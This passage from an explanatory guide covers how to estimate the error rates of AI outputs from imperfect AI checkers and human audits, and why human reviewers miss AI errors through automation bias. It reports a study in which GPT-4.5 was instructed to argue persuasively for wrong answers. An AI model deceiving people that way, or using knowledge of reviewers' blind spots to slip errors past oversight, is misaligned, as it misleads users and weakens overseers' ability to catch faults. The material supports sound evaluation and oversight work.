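In the example, this is (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI checkers. The paper also shows that whether the uncorrected flag rate is too high or too low depends on the true error rate. With this checker, it is too high when fewer than one answer in six is wrong, and too low when more are.

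The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the two rates it uses. The table shows the true error rate an operator would estimate from the same 7.8% flag rate under different assumptions.

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 4% (true) | 5.0% |
| 95% | 4% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 4% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 6% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 8% | below zero |

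A catch rate measured on easy planted errors will usually be too high. If the checker catches 95% of them, the estimate drops to 4.2%, which is below the true error rate. A mistake in the false alarm rate distorts the estimate more in this example because that rate applies to the 95% of answers that are correct.

The operator also knows both rates only approximately. If people label 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones to estimate these rates, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 5% plus or minus 4.9 points, which is almost useless. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which here would assign about 170 of the 200 to correct answers and narrow the margin to 3.9 points. But if the operator ignored the checker and had people judge 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be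 3.0 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. On comparisons of chatbot answers, none of seven AI judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly. On another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction is more useful when an operator can measure the rates once and apply them to many batches. It remains valid if the error rate changes from batch to batch, as long as the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same, but those two rates may change when a different model writes the outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction, using one set of rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence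 interval entirely below zero. The uncorrected estimate put Gemma 13 points behind.

The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by only 9 points, compared with 38 points for Qwen's answers. The formula divides by this difference, so when it is small, even small errors in the rates have a large effect on the result. An operator should therefore measure the rates again for every new model, and separately for each type of output if the checker handles some types better than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the estimate that allows for such variation.

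### Prediction-powered inference

A second method needs no separate measurement of the two rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine AI verdicts on a large number of items with human labels on a small random sample of them. Let *f* be the checker's verdict on an output and *y* the human label, each 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct". With *n* labelled outputs and *N* unlabelled ones, the estimate is

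error rate = (average of *f* over the *N* unlabelled outputs) − (average of *f* − *y* over the *n* labelled outputs)

The first average is the flag rate. The second is the amount by which the checker overstates the error rate, measured on the items that people also checked.

For example, people check a random 500 of the 10,000 answers and find 28 wrong, or 5.6%. The checker flagged 42 of the same 500, or 8.4%, so it overstated the error rate by 2.8 points. It flagged 7.8% of the other 9,500 answers, and subtracting 2.8 points leaves an estimate of 5.0%. This works even with a very biased checker, as long as the 500 answers are a random sample from the same batch.

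The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(V(*f* − *y*)/*n* + V(*f*)/*N*)

where V is the variance. With human labels alone, the margin would be 1.96 · √(V(*y*)/*n*). When *N* is large, the method therefore saves labels only if *f* − *y* varies less than *y* does. For verdicts of right or wrong, this roughly means that the checker must make fewer mistakes than the model it is checking. In the sample of 500, the checker made 26 mistakes (20 false alarms and 6 misses) and the model made 28. The AI verdicts add almost nothing, and the margin is 2.1 points with them and 2.0 without.

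Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the AI verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

error rate = human error rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the checker. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels, and the method estimates it from the data. Here it is about 0.5, which gives 5.6% + 0.5 × (7.8% − 8.4%) = 5.3%. The sample happened to have a higher flag rate than the rest of the batch, so it probably had a higher error rate too, and the formula lowers the estimate to correct for this. The margin shrinks to 1.6 points, which would take about 780 human labels without the checker.

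Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, but it cannot make up for a very poor judge. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### Why a checker can at best halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the checker's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, even the best unbiased correction needs at least half as many human labels as would be needed without the checker. The proof covers right-or-wrong verdicts, a checker that is right at least half the time, and human labels on a uniform random sample.

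If a checker makes as many mistakes as the model it checks, half of its flags will be wrong, however many errors it catches. Suppose a model gives 500 wrong answers out of 10,000, and the checker also makes 500 mistakes. If the checker catches 400 of the errors and misses 100, its other 400 mistakes must be false alarms, so only 400 of its 800 flags are right. If it catches 200 and misses 300, it raises 200 false alarms, so only 200 of its 400 flags are right.

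At best, the checker flags all 500 errors along with 500 correct answers. The operator then knows that the other 9,000 answers are correct, but each of the 1,000 flagged answers has a 50% chance of being wrong, which gives it a variance of 0.25. A tenth of the answers are flagged, so the average variance per answer is 0.025, compared with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 without the checker. The number of labels needed is proportional to this variance, so the checker cuts that number by a little less than half.

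In general, adding AI verdicts can make a sample of human labels as informative as one up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 under their conditions, which limits this factor to 2. If the checker makes only ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. Cutting the labels to a tenth would therefore require a checker that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

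A checker can agree with people often without reducing the human checking needed. In the running example, a checker that approved every answer would agree with people 95% of the time, but its approvals would give the operator no information about which answers were wrong.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues rarely found gains above a factor of two, and the gains were often much smaller. The main exception was a leading model judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The theorem also applies to newer models, but its limit doesn't hold when the checker is far more accurate than the model. This can happen when checking is much easier than producing the answer, as when a program runs code on tests.

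### How many outputs to check

An audit sample has to include enough unflagged answers to detect that roughly 1.1% of them are wrong. A random sample of 200 unflagged answers has about an 11% chance (0.989²⁰⁰) of containing no errors. An operator who finds none in 200 checks could easily conclude that the checker misses nothing, although 100 errors remain.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* random checks, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is roughly 3/*n*. This is because the probability of finding no errors is (1 − *x*)ⁿ when the error rate is *x*, and that probability falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*. After 200 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be 1.5%. It takes 300 such checks to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Finding one error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 checks.

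The operator has to choose *n* in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand. An operator who keeps checking more items until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

Random sampling is simple, but it isn't always the best use of reviewers' time. Errors are far more common among flagged answers, so checking a larger share of those gives a more precise estimate. The operator must then weight each result by the number of answers it represents. With 500 checks, the results might be as follows:

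| | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Answers represented by each check | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 780 | 156 | 80 | 5.0 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,220 | 344 | 4 | 26.8 | 107 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 84 | | 507 |

The estimate is 507 errors in 10,000 answers, or 5.1%, with a margin of about 1.2 points. A plain random sample of 500 has a margin of 1.9 points and would need to be about two and a half times as large to match it. This gain can exceed Dorner and colleagues' twofold limit because that limit assumes uniform sampling. Without the weights, the operator would report 84 errors in 500, or 16.8%, more than three times the weighted estimate. The number of missed errors remains uncertain, since four errors in 344 checks are consistent with about 30 to 270 errors among the unflagged answers.

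The same method works for rare groups and high-stakes cases. If 200 of the 10,000 answers concern drug doses, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten. The operator can instead check 100 dose answers and count each as representing two in the overall estimate. If 8 of the 100 are wrong, the error rate for doses is between about 4% and 15%. The operator should report this rate separately because the overall rate would hide it.

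Selection within each group still has to be random, and the operator has to record the selection probabilities. If reviewers decide what to check next based on what they just found, the usual intervals may no longer hold. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, and develops a model-ranking method without that assumption.

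### Reporting the result

Official guidance now includes much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. ExecutiveGov reports that a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralising from benchmark scores.

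Neither recommendation tells an operator which calculation to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used simulations to test methods for small evaluations, and it warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on AI scores. Many published papers run such tests after reporting that the AI judge agreed well with people. In the simulations, for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". These measures don't show whether the remaining disagreements all favour the same system.

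Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference with at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, AI verdicts are worth including if their squared correlation with the human labels is 0.4 or more, and a checker below 0.2 is too poor to use. The checker in the running example reaches 0.38, just short of worthwhile. For intervals, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests bootstrapping (recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the data) when samples are small, but Arawjo warns against it for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Following that warning is safer because Arawjo's simulations directly examined evaluations of this size.

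Under Fiedler's checklist, a report should include the correction method, the source and number of the human labels, the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate, and which kinds of random variation the interval accounts for. In the example, an operator could write: "People judged 500 randomly chosen answers. We combined their judgments with AI verdicts on the other 9,500 using PPI++ and estimated an error rate of 5.3% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.9%)." If the checker is weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable number.

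### Escalation with a calibrated threshold

An error rate describes a whole batch, but an operator must also decide which individual verdicts to accept. The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) accepts a verdict only if the AI judge's confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it passes the case to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, it gives no verdict. An operator can send those cases to people.

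Researchers can use a few hundred examples that people have already judged to set the threshold for accepting an AI judge's verdicts. Starting with the strictest threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that threshold would accept, and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds the target.

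Say the target is at most 10% disagreement. A strict threshold that accepts 200 cases with 10 disagreements has an observed rate of 5% and a 90% upper bound just under 8%, so it passes. A looser threshold that accepts 300 cases with 27 disagreements fails because its upper bound is over 11%, even though its observed rate is 9%.

This margin for chance makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement. It accepted verdicts on 56% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose GPT-4's threshold by the observed rate alone, GPT-4 met the target in only 48% of the splits.

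The judge's confidence also needs to reflect how likely people are to agree with it. The models overestimated this agreement, whether their confidence was measured from their output probabilities or by asking them directly. Jung and colleagues got better results by prompting the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results to measure its confidence. The guarantee still holds when the confidence measure is poor, but people have to judge more cases.

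The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration examples. It held in a test where different chatbots wrote the answers in the two sets, but the kind of task stayed the same. An operator who starts to process medical claims with a threshold calibrated on car insurance claims has no guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted cases, so the judge can still be badly wrong about a small group. Finally, it covers agreement with the majority of human raters, who may themselves be wrong.

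### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, but people make mistakes and often disagree. An average of 82% of raters sided with the majority on the cases that Jung and colleagues' system declined to judge, compared with 90% on the cases it accepted. Escalation therefore sends people the cases on which their labels are least reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch examined six sets of outputs that several people had rated on ordered scales. An individual rater matched the rounded average of the others 51% to 73% of the time, depending on the set.

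Even small reviewer error rates can badly distort an estimate when real errors are rare. If reviewers miss 10% of wrong answers and reject 2% of correct ones, they will report an error rate of 6.4% for the full batch when the true rate is 5%. For the unflagged answers, they will report 3.0% when the true rate is 1.1%, because most of the unflagged answers they reject are correct. An operator who knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can adjust for it with the same flag-rate correction used for AI checkers.

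The easiest precaution is to have a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first verdict, judge every output that the first reviewer marked as wrong. There are few of these, so this removes most of the false rejections with little extra work. To find errors that the first reviewer missed, the second should also judge a random share of the outputs that the first one passed. Neither reviewer should see the AI verdict beforehand. If reviewers tend to copy it, *f* − *y* shrinks towards zero, which removes both the correction and the evidence that it was needed.

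Having two people review the same sample separately also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists, the second reviewer found 75% of the errors the first one found. The second reviewer's list of 18 is therefore probably about 75% of the total, which makes 24. The two lists together contain 23 errors, so about one got past both reviewers. As with two AI checkers, this assumes that their misses are independent. If both reviewers lack the same piece of knowledge, such as a recent change in the law, the estimate will be too low, and only someone with that knowledge or a better source can find the errors it leaves out.

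## What people miss when they review AI output

People who judge an audit sample should work without seeing the AI's verdict, but everyday reviewers usually see the AI's output first. A programmer reads finished code that has already passed its tests, and a pathologist sees the software's estimate next to the tissue image. The AI's answer then influences the person checking it. Reviewers with AI help can do better on average and still miss errors they would have caught alone.

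### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where psychologists in the 1990s studied how pilots used automated cockpit systems. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the pilot misses a fault that the warning system failed to signal. In a commission error, the system signals an engine fire and the pilot shuts the engine down, even though the other instruments show that it is normal. Someone reviewing a report after an AI has checked it can make either mistake, by overlooking an error that the AI didn't flag or by deleting a correct sentence that it flagged.

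People also become less vigilant when a system has worked well for a long time, which researchers call complacency. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that when a machine takes over routine work, the person supervising it gets less of the practice needed to step in when it fails.

Medical researchers have counted commission errors directly by having doctors make a diagnosis, see a computer's advice and decide again. They call it a negative consultation when wrong advice changes a right diagnosis to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review that found negative consultation rates of 6% to 11%, and a 2017 analysis in which faulty advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely.

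In one experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on the screen. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The AI looks less helpful when estimates are judged only by whether they fall on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, specialists changed their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of the 560, which is similar to the older medical figures.

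Some of these changes may be ordinary variation. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and an expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below. But the denominator of the 7% also includes many assessments where this mistake was impossible, because the AI was right or the first estimate was already wrong. The rate must be higher among the assessments where the mistake was possible.

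The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have seen. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With these weights, a specialist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the 25% line, without ever accepting the AI's figure.

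With only ten seconds per image, the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. Specialists with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

### How AI help removes useful corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the effect of AI help on a much larger scale. They chose tasks on which both people and models often fail, including checking facts, detecting deception and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Each item received three judgments without AI help and three with each of two kinds of help, and the researchers took the most common answer in each group of three.

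In the first kind of help, a Claude Sonnet model proposed up to three answers in random order, with short reasons, and the person chose one. In the second, a Gemini model split the item into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. The person could edit those answers and had to answer the remaining questions.

AI help barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On the items that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The table converts the published percentages into right answers per 1,000 items.

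| People's right answers | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help, compared with Sonnet | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| Without help, compared with Gemini | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained 48 right answers where the model was right and lost 56 where it was wrong. These changes almost cancel in the average, but the losses matter more, because an operator who already has the model's answer gains nothing from a reviewer who repeats it. Only the 127 corrections people made where the model was wrong could have improved on it, and 56 of those disappeared. With Gemini, reviewers' accuracy rose by two points, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed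 the loss of 52 of 132 corrections.

These comparisons are observational. The team collected the three sets of judgments in separate studies and cannot show that it assigned people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. All the unassisted judgments on unsafe plans came from just 11 people. The table also depends on what each model answered on its own. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from those answers.

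Even so, AI help is the most likely explanation for most of the loss. The falls were about the same size with two models that gave different kinds of help. People's choices among Sonnet's suggestions also fit this explanation. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset, and 16% of the time on a dataset about which of two replies a person had preferred. Picking at random would have done better. People couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the reasons Sonnet gave for it or its general plausibility probably misled them.

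The loss also makes people less useful as a second checker. Without AI help, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, so a person added more protection than a second model of similar accuracy. Shi and colleagues' percentages imply that AI help raised the correlation to about 0.62 with Sonnet and 0.68 with Gemini, which made people no more independent of the model than another model would have been.

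### Why it is hard to pick the right answer afterwards

Because people and models fail on different items, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would do much better than relying on either alone. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and people without help were right on another 12.7%, so perfect choices would have given 78.0%.

The team tried many automatic rules for making this choice, most based on how confident the model or the people were. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than the better single source's.

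Choosing between the model's answer and the human one only matters when one is right and the other is wrong. With Sonnet and unassisted people, that happened on 28.2% of items, and the people were right in 45% of those cases. Without other information, the choice is therefore close to a coin toss. Choosing by confidence improves on that only a little, and it keeps wrong answers that the model is confident in. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet are picked at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini, and 64% for human raters when agreement among them is used in place of stated confidence.

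Another approach was to have a language model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. This did about as well as AI alone. The model's instructions were based on patterns from an earlier study, such as people being better at noticing emotional manipulation, but those patterns didn't carry over well to the new tasks. One trained rule reached 44% on a set of reasoning questions where people and a small Qwen model each got about 40%, but no rule worked consistently across datasets.

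### Checks that could not have found the fault

People can also miss faults in AI work even when they check it actively. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in another two, and passed them despite a fault in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

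Participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, for example, a program had to add up a club member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Testing will help only if the reviewer first thinks of refunds as something that could go wrong.

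Participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent faults. In only 35 did they produce evidence of the fault by testing something relevant to the task, and in five of those they did not recognise what the evidence meant. A log that records whether reviewers opened the file and ran a test would therefore have made most of the failed reviews look diligent.

The improvement in the second round came from better checks, since the share of tasks with extra checks stayed at about 92%. By then, participants had seen how their first three programs performed, but their average confidence hardly changed. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

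The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall figures depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted. These figures don't predict how many faults programmers miss at work. Participants said they would check more carefully there if the stakes were high.

Seeing a failure seemed to make participants vigilant again, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failing tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with research on complacency.

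### Trust that feedback does not correct

Reviewers might learn from experience which AI systems to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students and GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The students answered science and logic questions and then discussed five of them with the model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others.

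In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among students who had been told the right answer after each earlier conversation, it persuaded 67% of those it had previously advised well and 21% of those it had advised badly. Among students who had not been told, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, so without feedback, the model's four earlier mistakes had no detectable effect on how much students trusted it.

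Students' trust in the model was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The team had expected trust to grow as the model proved reliable. In another experiment, students received no feedback, and the fifth question was one they were unsure about. On that question, the model persuaded 89% of the students it had misled four times and 90% of those it had advised correctly.

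We can infer little about ordinary chatbots from these rates, because an assistant instructed to deceive is an extreme case. The effect of feedback is more relevant to review. People who approve a report often never find out whether it was right, so they may review hundreds of outputs without learning anything about the AI's reliability. Telling reviewers the audit sample's results for work they approved would give them some of that feedback.

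### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When reviewers can't tell whether an output is right, it is useful for them to say so, because someone better informed can then check it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI affects whether people admit they don't know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, chosen because the AI model almost always answered them wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

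In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. Across the groups that had no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Where the researchers measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People with AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some must have accepted wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it.

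Small payments reduced the problem. Participants in some groups earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When every question carried a reminder of this, people with access to AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without payments. People without AI declined 41% of the time with the same payments. Showing the AI's answer automatically, instead of letting people choose whether to consult it, made little difference. With money at stake, people shown the answer declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% without AI.

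Relying on the AI may have been a reasonable bet, because AI models are usually right about simple facts. Several newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the advice is usually right. The experiments are better evidence that people rarely notice when a fluent answer is about something the model doesn't know. If reviewers rarely use a "can't tell" button on a review form, that doesn't show they understood everything they approved.

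### When reviewers leave one kind of error in place

Reviewers can also turn an AI's random errors into a systematic error by correcting them more fully in one direction than the other. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports signs of this among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher re-marked a student's exercise that had been given 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI system.

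When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' new marks were an average of 1.59 points from the correct mark if they believed the 5 came from an AI, compared with 1.39 points if they believed it came from a colleague. This raw difference is about 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

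Goulas and colleagues call this distance the "grading fairness gap", but it measures only how far a teacher's mark is from the correct one. It does not compare groups of students, so the experiment is not evidence that reviewers add social bias. The experiment does suggest that if an AI grader marked one group of students too harshly more often than others, teachers would leave more of that error in place than if a colleague had made it.

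On average, the teachers rated the AI lower than a human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility. But those who rated its ability and responsibility more highly left more of its harsh mark in place, and these two perceptions statistically accounted for over half of the label's effect. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the people a school might well choose to supervise an AI grader. The label's effect is small, however, and teachers made substantial errors under both labels even though the list showed which answers were right.

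### When people with AI help do better

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, so they could become too certain when the same shadow on an X-ray misled both them and the AI. The paper concludes that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or an AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

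The pathologists were also reluctant to change their minds, and moved to the AI's side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 assessments. They and the radiologists were trained in the task and could form their own opinion from the image, whereas most people can't check an AI's answer about a turtle's colour from memory. How much reviewers know about a case probably affects whether they rely on the AI too much or too little.

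*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination also tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to underperform it when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Review consists mostly of decisions, and as models improve, more of it will involve work that the model does better than the reviewer.

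In a study published the same year, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code, an early example of AI help designed for reviewers. People using CriticGPT did better than people alone but, as Shi and colleagues note, did not surpass the model alone. The teams found about as many bugs as the model did and reported fewer that didn't exist, because people could check its specific objections and remove false alarms.

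A more recent study, on fact-checking, had more favourable results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Help from an AI assistant further improved the human raters' accuracy. Raters relied on the assistant more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence without its verdict.

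Two of Shi and colleagues' datasets show how much the effect of AI help depends on what the assistant knows. One contained questions about when laws or medical guidance call for treating groups differently. People without help answered only 38% of the held-out questions correctly, and both kinds of AI help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The other contained factual questions that people answered correctly about 80% of the time on their own, probably because many of them searched the web. The assistant could not search, and its suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points.

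## Choosing which outputs people review, and in what order they see things

An operator can choose which outputs people review and what they see first. These choices affect how many errors reviewers find and how many hours they need, though the operator can't stop reviewers from being swayed by a fluent wrong answer.

### Which outputs to send to people

In the running example, the checker flags 780 of 10,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and passes the other 9,220, of which 100 are wrong. If people review only the flagged answers, they will miss all 100 errors in the passed answers, however careful they are.

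The table compares four selection rules. It assumes that a reviewer needs 5 minutes to check a flag that points to a specific problem and 10 minutes to review an answer without such a flag, the times used in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). In the third row, the checker has low confidence in 400 of its flags and 400 of its passes, and 30 of those passes are wrong. The software follows the checker's verdict on everything else.

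| People review | Answers reviewed | Hours | Wrong answers that go out unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,602 | 0 |
| Only flagged answers | 780 | 65 | 100 |
| Only answers the checker is unsure of | 800 | 100 | 70 |
| Flagged answers and a random 5% of the rest | 1,240 | 142 | 95 |

Reviewing everything takes about 1,540 hours more than reviewing only the flagged outputs. If people notice half of the 100 extra errors, they spend about 31 more hours for each one they find. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but hardly for film recommendations.

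Reviewing only the checker's low-confidence cases works if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to single out. Even when this method works, it misses wrong answers that the checker gives with high confidence.

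The random 5% contains only about five of the 100 missed errors, so reviewing it leaves most of them in the batch. Its purpose is to show what kinds of error the checker misses.

Reviewers who have time left after checking flagged outputs can go through the rest in order of risk. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. An AI system flags contradictions in a case file, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, and a statistical model scores each case by how often similar cases contained errors in the past. Reviewers check the flagged cases first, then the riskiest unflagged ones. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much.

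The factor of seven depends on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has tested on these cases. In the simulation, 80% of flags are right, compared with 51% in the running example, and reviewers correct 80% of flagged errors but only 50% of those they must search for. The advantage held when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions widely. The simulation also includes errors that the AI can't flag, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The risk model can at least send a reviewer to such a case, but it learns from errors that people have already found, so some cases must still be chosen at random to discover new kinds of error.

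### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The software can show reviewers the AI's answer immediately or hold it back until they have given their own. Psychologists call the second design a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can copy the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI more than explaining its advice did. However, people tended to like and trust the more effective designs less, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort.

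*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports a study that also supports having people form their own judgment first. Both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before anything else, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

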